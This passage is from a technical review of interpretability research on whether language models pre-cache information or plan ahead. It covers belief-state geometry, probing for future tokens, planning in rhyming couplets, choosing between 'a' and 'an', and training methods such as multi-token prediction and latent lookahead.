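The split also helps explain an earlier result. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how Othello models generalise to a new task. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and checked which unseen boards the model tended to label alike. If a model generalises from the board state, its labels for different boards should be unrelated.

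The transformer didn't fully distinguish between different boards. Its score for telling them apart was 0.625 when they had different legal moves, but only 0.458 when they had the same ones. The four other network types tested showed the same pattern. In a separate test, a model was fine-tuned to output the board. Even when it produced the wrong board, the legal moves on that board often exactly matched those on the correct one.

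Rofin and colleagues argue that the direct part of the gradient causes this bias, because it favours the squares that decide the legal moves. The explanation fits, but it connects two different measurements. The influences that Rofin and colleagues report describe how well a probe can read a square, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured what a model does after fine-tuning. A model may contain information that it doesn't rely on when it learns a new task.

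There is evidence that next-token training leaves a good deal of information about the whole board in a transformer, even though the model tends to group boards by their legal moves. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to report which colour had more tiles on the board, which depends as much on squares that don't help predict moves as on those that do. The transformer that had learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

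### Whether useless distinctions reach the last layer

Othello suggests that distinctions irrelevant to the next token fade towards the output. Work on belief states tests this with data for which the ideal predictor is known exactly. The data come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states at random and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state. The belief state is the probability the observer should assign to each hidden state given all the tokens so far. If b is the belief state, as a row of probabilities, and T(x) is the matrix of probabilities for emitting token x while moving from one state to another, then the belief after seeing x is:

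new b = b · T(x) / ( sum of the entries of b · T(x) )

Two different belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. One example is a process that produces bits in groups of three. The first two bits are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If an observer knows that a new group has just begun, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the observer needs the first bit to predict the third. For example, if the second bit is 1, the third is 1 when the first was 0, and 0 when the first was 1.

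In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on this process, which has 36 distinct belief states. A linear map could recover the belief states from all layers taken together, but not from the last layer or any other single layer. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The model therefore kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next token, and it spread them over several layers.

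Belief states remained readable up to the last layer in a model trained on a second process, in which different belief states always imply different next-token probabilities. This fits the idea that the last layer keeps the distinctions needed to predict the next token, while other distinctions can disappear earlier.

Under the theory, a network must keep such distinctions only if it carries everything forward in one running state, as a recurrent network does. A transformer can go back to the first bit's embedding later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implications for transformers are less obvious, so their finding is more informative than if it simply followed from the theory. Their models were tiny, though, with 64 numbers per vector and a context of ten tokens.

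Large models seem to keep more information about the belief state. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to work out each process from the prompt alone. Linear probes recovered the belief states well (R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer), and their accuracy stayed high in later layers. In two of the four families of processes, the vectors held more information about the belief state than the next-token probabilities did.

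Balcells and colleagues also changed this additional information without changing the implied next token, and probes could still detect the change in later layers. So these models represent distinctions that are useless for predicting the next token, but the researchers did not establish whether those distinctions affect later predictions.

In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues isolate exactly the information in a belief state that affects only later tokens. If E is the matrix that turns a belief state into next-token probabilities, then moving the belief in a direction d with d · E = 0 leaves those probabilities unchanged. They pretrained small four-layer transformers on hidden Markov data and then trained them further on a reward that ignored part of the belief state. Without weight decay, the ignored information that affects the next token stayed at least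 90% as readable as before, while the ignored information that affects only later tokens stayed between 57% and 100% as readable.

The ignored information disappeared almost completely only after 50,000 steps of strong weight decay, and only under objectives that did not reward keeping any of it. With the same weight decay, a model that was also penalised for drifting from its pretrained predictions kept 64% of the information. These results come from training after pretraining, but they suggest that distinctions useless for predicting the next token erode first and are still hard to remove.

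A layer may still hold a distinction that a probe fails to find. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) cites a proof by Nikolaou and others that two different inputs almost surely never produce exactly the same vector at any layer. The proof assumes standard random starting weights and shows that the result still holds after training. So even the last layer technically distinguishes "Barack Obama" from every other beginning, but the difference can be so small, or encoded in such a complicated way, that neither a probe nor the model itself can use it.

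### Grammar without pre-caching

Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, to see what pre-caching contributes to language. Across ten seeds each, ordinary models averaged a loss of 2.53 and myopic models 3.29. The researchers conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching, although they measured loss here, not the coherence of generated stories.

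The next analysis covered 21 features at each token. Ten were parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and ten were dependency tags, which describe a word's grammatical role. The last was how far into the original story the token appeared. The model couldn't infer this from the token's position in its input, because it saw only 64-token excerpts from random places in the stories.

Probes found the grammatical features about equally well in the myopic and ordinary models. In the ordinary models, the direct influence on these features was significantly greater than the pre-cached influence in all four layers. A model can evidently learn simple grammar without a training signal from later tokens. This makes sense because the next word depends heavily on the current word's part of speech.

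By contrast, pre-caching influenced the feature for position in the story more than direct learning did in the second and third layers. This influence appeared only at a certain point in training, when the researchers suspect a circuit involving the feature was forming. A model probably has to combine clues from many earlier tokens to estimate how far along a story is, so earlier positions may learn to prepare those clues.

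### Why the gap is so much larger than in GPT-2

The myopia gap on TinyStories is 0.76, more than six times the 0.12 that *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* reports for GPT-2. With a gap of 0.76, the myopic model gives the correct token less than half as much probability, on average, as the ordinary model does. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | GPT-2 | TinyStories |
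|---|---|---|
| Text | web-search passages | simple children's stories |
| Training sequences | 4.6 million, seen once | 256,000, seen about four times |
| Training steps | about 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Numbers per vector | 768 | 128 |
| Can later losses train the key and value weights? | yes | no |
| Ordinary loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |

The main cause is probably that the studies cut the gradient in different places, though this is an inference from their designs and neither experiment isolates it. In the GPT-2 experiment, later losses could still train the matrices that turn earlier vectors into keys and values.

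In the TinyStories experiment, those matrices learned only from cases in which a position attends to itself, though the queries at later positions could still adapt to the existing keys. Attention can still work under these conditions, since myopic models with the same cut solved the Majority task, but their larger gap probably reflects both a failure to prepare information and a failure to learn how to retrieve it.

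The stories may also widen the gap. They are short and simple and repeat character names, so a model can predict many tokens by copying from earlier text. Copying a repeated phrase relies on induction heads, which need pre-caching. Nobody has tested this explanation on these two datasets.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. The TinyStories model's layers have about a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-2's, but Wu and colleagues found that the gap grows with size in models of 70 million parameters or more. If the same held for smaller models, the TinyStories gap should be the smaller one. The short training run could also matter, because a myopic model might learn more slowly. However, the myopic model's loss was well above the ordinary model's from very early in training. Training one model on one dataset with both cuts would show how much the cut itself contributes.

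The stricter cut strengthens the finding about grammar, because these models learned parts of speech even though losses at later tokens could not train the vectors of earlier tokens or the keys and values made from them.

### A ratio for finished models

Training a large model twice to measure influences is impractical, so Rofin and colleagues also devised a measure that needs only the finished model. They remove a feature from the vector at one position and record how much each following prediction changes, using the same measure of difference that the tuned lens is trained to minimise. The ratio is:

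Q = total change in the predictions after the next one / change in the next prediction

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and all the later ones by a total of 0.1, Q is 0.5. Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, assuming that the model already predicts the data perfectly. Q applies only to the model at the end of training, so it can't show how a feature first developed.

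They applied this to Gemma 2 2B, using 14,565 features that a sparse autoencoder had found at layer 15. For each feature, they chose texts in which it was especially active and measured the effect of removing it over about ten tokens. Many features had a Q between 0.1 and 1.1, so removing one often changed the next prediction more than it changed all the later ones combined.

One of the lowest feature values, 0.011, was for the article "An", which makes sense because "An" restricts the next word. The highest, about 13,700, was for class and method definitions in computer code. High values were also common for web-development libraries, software licences and colons.

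Features related to code, mathematics or text structure had more extreme Q values in both directions. The standard deviation of Q on a logarithmic scale was 1.63 for these features and 1.23 for the rest. Adding high-Q features to the model's vectors during text generation produced more code and punctuation, while adding low-Q features did not. The researchers suggest that code requires pre-caching because a model must track formal structure, such as which brackets are still open.

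The very high values could partly result from the division. In code, the next token is often nearly certain, so removing a feature barely changes that prediction. The researchers kept features whose total effect was at least 0.05. If a feature with a Q of 13,700 had a total effect of 0.05, removing it would change the next prediction by less than 0.000004. Such a feature mostly affects later tokens, but it doesn't necessarily affect them strongly.

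Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from Gemma's layer-15 vectors, and measured how much each map relied on each feature. This reliance correlated negatively with Q at every distance, so the maps tended to rely more on features that mainly serve the next prediction. One would instead expect high-Q features to be the most useful for predicting later tokens.

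They take this as strong evidence that one can predict later tokens from a vector mostly because of breadcrumbs. The result supports this for linear predictions from one layer. But a linear map can use only features that point towards particular words, and pre-cached information need not point towards any. For example, a feature marking the inside of a class definition could guide attention at many later positions without indicating which word will appear at any of them.

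## Whether models prepare and use particular later words

A linear map can predict tokens several places ahead from a vector in a middle layer of Gemma 2, but Rofin and colleagues found that the map relies mostly on features that help predict the next token. A vector could contain information about a later word for several reasons, although researchers often treat such predictions as signs that a model plans its text.

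The claim that a later word can be decoded from a model's vectors is fairly weak. For example, given the text "Madison Square Garden is located in", a probe on the vector at "in" might output "York", the word after next. The vector might encode "York", or it might encode only "New", with the probe outputting "York" because it has learned that "York" often follows. A stronger claim is that the vector provides more information about the later word than the regularities of ordinary text would. It is stronger still to claim that the model uses this information when it writes, because even if the vector encodes "York", the model could work out "York" from scratch after writing "New".

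### Reading later words from a single vector

The "Madison Square Garden" example comes from *Future Lens*, an early study of the question by Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023). They tried to recover up to three tokens beyond the next one from a single vector in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. One method used a linear map from the vector at "in" to the final vector one position later. In another, they copied the vector at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. This worked best when the unrelated prompt consisted of ten vectors trained to bring out the later tokens, rather than real text.

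The trained prompt recovered later tokens with more than 48% accuracy. Bigram statistics gave 20.1% for the token after next. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers for later tokens and in the last layer for the next token. The two-jobs account predicts this pattern, because the upper layers turn the vector into a prediction that is used only at its own position.

The 48% overstates what can be recovered from the vector alone. When Pal and colleagues tested for "York", they gave the model the word "New", which it could use to help complete the phrase. The linear maps used only the vector, and at layer 14 they got about 25% right, not much better than the bigram statistics. The study also sampled only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are easier than average. The trained prompt recovered the token after next in 95% of cases when GPT-J's confidence in its next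 token was over 90%, but in only 26% when it was below 30%.

Newer and larger models don't seem to encode tokens much further ahead on ordinary text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families continue passages from a large, general text collection, then trained linear probes to predict the token k places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew. At eight tokens ahead, probes at every layer did no better than guessing the most frequent tokens.

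This limits only what such a probe can find. A linear probe from a vector of 5,120 numbers to a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, as in Qwen3-32B, has about 780 million weights, but Ma and Rui trained theirs on 1,000 passages. A probe trained on more data might find a little more.

Exact tokens may also be the wrong thing to look for far ahead in the text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for kinds of event instead. They had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each, and used a language model to mark the 23,355 main events. The labels recorded whether each event changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. They then probed the vector at the end of each event for the labels of later events.

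The probes beat a baseline based only on how common each label was, for at least four events ahead. Some of this may be predictable from the story so far. After a quarrel, for example, a reader might well expect more trouble between the characters. To measure how much was predictable this way, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on text embeddings from a separate model. Probes on the story-writing models' vectors beat these only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a score from 0 to 1.

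Because of the causal mask, a vector can't contain more information about the future than the text so far and the model's weights do. But it can make some of that information easier to extract, including information about what the model itself tends to write. The advantage that Jung and colleagues found for the next event is of this kind.

How far ahead a model's vectors can predict its output may also depend on how much it has already written. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for 60 random guesses at people's heights. Early in the list, the vectors explained little of the variation in the number eight tokens ahead. Later, they explained nearly 80% of it in Llama and almost all of it in Qwen. The researchers think a model's plan keeps shifting at first because a human-written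 prompt is unfamiliar to it, then settles as the model's own text accumulates.

Repetition could also explain these results. The models always wrote their most likely token, which tends to produce repetition, and a repeating list is easy to predict from its own recent numbers. Comparing the results with those of a text-only predictor, as the study of stories did, would help tell the two explanations apart.

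### Foresight in chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can test how early the models' vectors reveal the answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used 12 tasks, from general knowledge to many-step puzzles. They trained a small nonlinear probe for each layer of two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks.

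In one puzzle, the model has to say whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. It counts the occurrences in writing and then answers. The probe's accuracy stayed around 50% during the count, no better than guessing, and exceeded 90% only after the last digit. In another puzzle, the model has to say whether a path connects two points. The answer became readable only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

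These models score close to chance on such puzzles when they have to answer immediately. A single pass through the layers isn't enough to work out the answer, so a probe can't find it until the written steps have solved most of the puzzle. The short horizon therefore reflects what the network can compute in one pass, and isn't evidence that next-token training removes information about the future.

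On easier tasks, the early vectors gave a rough hint of the answer. Xu and colleagues interpret this as pattern matching, because the probe's output settled only near the end of the reasoning. Even so, signals of this kind let Qwen3-32B skip its written reasoning on up to 16.2% of problems with almost no loss of accuracy.

### What a successful or failed probe can establish

Sion (2026) argues in *Before the Choice* that researchers should distinguish three things: information about a possible future, a process that computes that future, and the information's effect on what the model does. A probe gives evidence only about the information, and that evidence can be misleading.

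Sion's own experiments looked for information about paths that a model could have taken but didn't. A probe that can read which option the model chose may be able to find the right unchosen path by elimination. Sion therefore built pairs of puzzles in which the model's choice, the remaining options and certain vectors for those options were identical, but a different unchosen option led onwards. A decoder given only the identical parts must give the same answer for both puzzles. That answer is wrong for at least one of them, so the decoder's accuracy can't exceed 50%.

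The probe on the model's vectors scored 52.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. Sion does not conclude that the model represents no unchosen paths. The result applies only to this probe and these data, and a probe of another kind, or at another layer or position, might succeed.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that a probe can also succeed on information that the model hardly uses. They gave models the first sentence of a short story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last vector of the prompt predicted the animal well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1.

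They then replaced that vector, at every layer, with the one from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the vector determined the animal, the model should have written the other prompt's animal. Every model they tested did so in less than 10% of cases and mostly kept the original animal. The vector contained information about the animal, but the model's choice evidently depended much more on other positions or on what it computed later. Jung and colleagues found something similar in their study of stories. Pushing vectors towards social events reliably produced more of them in OLMo-3.1-32B but not in Gemma-4-31B, even though Gemma-4-31B had the most readable information about coming events.

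Hanna and Ameisen therefore use the word "planning" only when a representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write words in between that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the vector at "Texas" may already contain "Austin", and the model may use it two positions later. But "is" would follow in any case, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

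### Rhyming couplets

A rhyming couplet is a good test of both conditions, because the second line must end in a rhyme with a known word, and the model must write several other words first. The best-known result comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. When they inserted "green", which does not rhyme, the model wrote it.

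This result passes both tests, but it rests on a few examples from one closed model. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten rhymes and computed the average vector for each rhyme. To push a model from one rhyme to another, they used the difference:

steering vector = 1.5 · ( average h(i, k) over lines ending in "-ain" − average h(i, k) over lines ending in "-ick" )

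They added this vector at one layer and one position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For example, after a line about a house of "reddish brick", Gemma2 9B normally ended the second line with "every trick", but with steering it was more likely to end it with "sun and rain".

Steering at the last word worked in all the models. All but a few of the weakest rhymers produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

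To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the model no longer had a word to rhyme with, but it still produced the right rhyme more often than chance. The same was true of lines written under steering. The earlier words in the second line must therefore have made an ending with the right rhyme more likely.

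The meaning of these results depends on the position. The vector at "brick" has to represent how the word sounds. Changing that sound to "-ain" gives the model a different word to rhyme with, so it would write a different ending even if it did nothing to prepare the rhyme until the end of the second line. The line break has no sound of its own, so information about the rhyme can be there only if the model has copied it from the previous word. A model that relies on this copy has therefore made some preparation.

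Ma and Rui used probes to look for the coming rhyme word in 14 models. At least in the largest model of each family, the probes identified the word much more accurately at the line break than at the words that followed. In Gemma-3, the difference in accuracy between the line break and the first word after it grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

They then used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differ in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". If the model writes a second line ending in "appear" after a prompt ending in "fright", the patched vector has carried the rhyme. The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the vectors of all layers at one position:

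| Model | Vectors replaced at the rhyme word | Vectors replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. The other models kept using the rhyme word itself, although at least the large Qwen and Llama models also had the information at the line break.

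Patching one layer at a time shows at which layer the change takes place. In the lower layers of Gemma-3-27B, replacing the vector at the rhyme word redirected the rhyme, while replacing the one at the line break had no effect. Around layer 30 of 62, this reversed, and at layer 33 replacing the vector at the line break redirected 63% of the rhymes. This estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). A separate experiment with steering vectors, which used more data, showed the same pattern in all three of the largest models.

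To find out how information about the rhyme reaches the line break, Ma and Rui looked for attention heads there that attend to the rhyme word. One put about 99% of its attention weight on that word. They replaced the vector at the rhyme word, recorded the resulting outputs of selected heads at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. With the five strongest heads, all in layers 28 and 30, this redirected 57% of the rhymes, about 90% as many as replacing the whole vector had. Patching heads one at a time or patching the feed-forward parts had no measurable effect.

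It isn't clear why Gemma-3-27B differs from the rest. Size can't be the whole reason, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger. The tokenizer can't be the whole reason either. Gemma's tokenizer separates the comma from the line break, while the Qwen and Llama tokenizers merge them into one token, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also have separate tokens and don't use the line break.

### How the couplet studies fit together

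*What's the plan?* calls implicit planning a universal mechanism, while *Where's the Plan?* finds a planning site at the line break in one of 14 models. Their measurements hardly conflict, and the disagreement is mostly about whether to count the rhyme word as a possible planning site. Both studies find that changing the rhyme word affects the later rhyme in nearly all models, and that changing the line break does so in Gemma-3-27B. The only other model in which Maar and colleagues could steer at the line break was Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

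The results on Qwen3 are harder to reconcile. Hanna and Ameisen steered the models by changing the features for the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line. The larger Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, so there was forward planning. But the words before the rhyme did not seem to help the models reach it. With the steering still on, a model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original second line, minus its last word, as after the line it had written under steering. Maar and colleagues, by contrast, report backward planning in Qwen3, as in every other family they tested.

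The tests differ in the information the model has when it fills in the last word. Maar and colleagues delete the first line, so even a weak hint in the second line can raise the score above chance. Hanna and Ameisen keep steering the model strongly towards the new rhyme, so a weak hint adds little. They also steer with a selected set of features, which they say misses many of the relevant ones, whereas an average difference between vectors includes everything that distinguishes the two rhymes.

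Both results would make sense if the models prepare the rhyme only a few words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen describe a circuit in Qwen3 in which features that mark the approaching end of a line cause the model to attend to the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound. In the 14-billion-parameter model, Hanna and Ameisen sometimes found a feature for a specific word, such as "night", shortly before the model wrote "in the night". When Maar and colleagues traced steering in Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried 59% to 93% of the effect in their examples, and these heads usually mattered only towards the end of the line. To end a line with a phrase like "sun and rain", a model needs to prepare the rhyme no more than two words ahead.

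In many models, a later rhyme can influence the words before it, but planning a particular word by the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, seems much rarer. Even in Gemma-3-27B, where patching shows that the model carries a rhyme across the line break, it could be carrying a sound rather than a chosen word.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

With a rhyme, the later word is several tokens away. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word right after the article, so preparing a later word can be part of predicting the next token.

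Suppose a text reads "Someone who handles financial records is", and an article is certain to follow. The probability of "an" is then:

p("an") = Σ p(w), summed over all words w that begin with a vowel sound

If the model predicts "accountant" with probability 0.7 and "bookkeeper" with 0.3, it should give "an" a probability of 0.7. If the text continues with "an", its loss is −log 0.7, or about 0.36. A model that used only the overall frequency of "an", say a tenth of all articles, would have a loss of −log 0.1, or about 2.3. So the loss on "an" alone rewards forecasting "accountant", even in myopic training.

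Hanna and Ameisen tested this with 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Qwen3-14B chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always chose "a". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and activated other features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the coming word made the model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models much better at it. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default.

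The features for the coming word "accountant" seem to affect the choice of "an" through intermediate steps, and not just because the vector for "accountant" happens to point towards "an" in the output. When the researchers boosted these features but froze all the others, most of the effect disappeared. They found similar features in a second task, in which the model had to write "there is 1" or "there are 2" after a subtraction. The model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation is less plausible for the second task. The smaller models could do the subtraction but wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

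Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied how three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters represent whether a word begins with a vowel sound. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". The classifier was also right about nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", so the embeddings contain a direction for the sound and not just for the first letter.

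One experiment tested whether the models use this direction by having them translate a Chinese sentence containing an invented token. The invented tokens differed from one another only along this direction. The models' preference moved from "a" towards "an" as the token's embedding moved towards the vowel end. The models had not seen these tokens in training, so they could not have memorised which article goes with each one.

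When a model writes normally, though, it has to choose the article before the noun exists. Kim and Lee used the Future Lens approach to look for a forecast. For each layer, they trained a map W from the vector that predicts the article to the final vector one position later, which predicts the noun. In the late layers, the noun was among the map's top five tokens in about 90% of cases, well above the result for randomly chosen tokens. If d is the direction for a vowel sound in the embeddings, then the corresponding direction in the earlier vector is:

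s = Wᵀ · d / ‖ Wᵀ · d ‖

Changing the vector only along s, from the value typical of "a" to the value typical of "an" or the reverse, flipped the model's choice of article in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layers.

The 90% figure for forecasts applies only when the model's top predictions were the right article and the right noun. The steering result also has another possible explanation. The word after "an" nearly always starts with a vowel sound, so the map may have learned to link that sound to the article itself rather than to a forecast of the noun. Changing the vector along s would then change the article directly. The experiments on Qwen3 make a forecast more likely, because the researchers found and changed features for the noun.

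Small models seem able to prepare and use a later noun when it is easy to foresee. Kim and Lee kept only examples that their models already got right, whereas the descriptions that the smallest Qwen3 models failed on were more like riddles. In question answering, Maar and colleagues found the effect in all 23 of their models, including those with 1 billion parameters. When they steered the models at the question mark, for example from "eye" towards "heart", the models used "an" less often and "a" more often before naming the organ.

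Rhymes may be similar to articles. People who write couplets usually have the rhyme in mind before they finish the line, so guessing the rhyme helps a reader guess the words that lead up to it. Training on next-token loss therefore creates some incentive to anticipate writers' plans, in addition to any incentive for pre-caching. This incentive is probably weak at the line break, where knowing "rabbit" hardly helps to predict "His", and stronger near the end of the line. That would fit the short range of preparation in most of the open models.

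### Training models to look further ahead

If next-token training rewards look-ahead only where it helps predict the next word, researchers could reward look-ahead directly. Ordinary training uses teacher forcing, which means the model always reads the true text, whatever it predicted. A model that fails to predict "an" therefore still reads it before predicting "accountant". According to Hanna and Ameisen, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan suggested in 2024 that teacher forcing may reduce the pressure to plan.

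*Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle to show how much preparing for later words can matter. Several paths lead away from one starting point, and the model has to write the path that ends at a given goal. In training, the model reads the correct path up to each step, so after the first step it only needs to look up which point comes next. Only the first step requires the model to know which path leads to the goal, and practice at looking up links doesn't teach it that. Models with ordinary training learned the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones.

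Multi-token prediction, which the developers of DeepSeek-V3 used, adds output parts that predict tokens further ahead from the same position:

L = − Σ log p( x(i+k) | x(1), …, x(i) ), summed over all positions i and over k from 1 to K

With K = 1, this is the ordinary next-token loss. With a larger K, each vector also has to support predicting later tokens without the tokens in between. Predicting one extra token didn't solve the puzzle, and even four extra tokens didn't solve it with the longer paths.

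Mahajan and colleagues instead add a single output that predicts a summary of the text to come:

L = next-token loss + error in the predicted summary

One version of the summary lists the tokens that occur somewhere in the following text, in any order. With this version, small models solved the puzzle perfectly. But such a list includes many words that no one could foresee, so the second version instead uses a vector from a separate model trained to read text backwards from the end. In models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the second version improved scores on maths and coding tests by up to 5% compared with next-token and multi-token training. The multi-token models in this comparison predicted only one extra token.

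The researchers discarded the extra output after training the small models, so the improvement on the puzzle must come from the rest of the network. This suggests that the vectors contain more information about what comes later in the text. But higher scores don't show what the vectors contain, or whether the models use information about particular later words.

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model runs as well as its loss. At selected positions, before writing a token, the model feeds its last-layer vector back in as the next input, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. Training pushes each resulting vector towards one of the tokens to come. These vectors can all attend to one another, so an expectation about a later token can correct the choice of the next one. In a Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell might allow a 1 or a 3,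 but if a later cell in the same row can only be a 3, the first must be a 1.

Unlike in an ordinary transformer, later computation can use the last-layer vector here, so what the top layer adds may be useful for more than the next token. The table gives the accuracy of this method, of an ordinary model, and of one with equally many extra "pause" tokens that give it time but no training in look-ahead:

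| Task | Ordinary | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Logic questions (ProsQA) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Noci and colleagues also examined the added vectors and report that they hold several possible states at once. This is evidence about representations as well as scores, but an ordinary transformer doesn't have these vectors. Some of the gain may also come from extra computation. The model can process all its pause tokens in one pass, whereas each vector it feeds back requires another pass through all the layers, which gives it many more steps to work out the answer.
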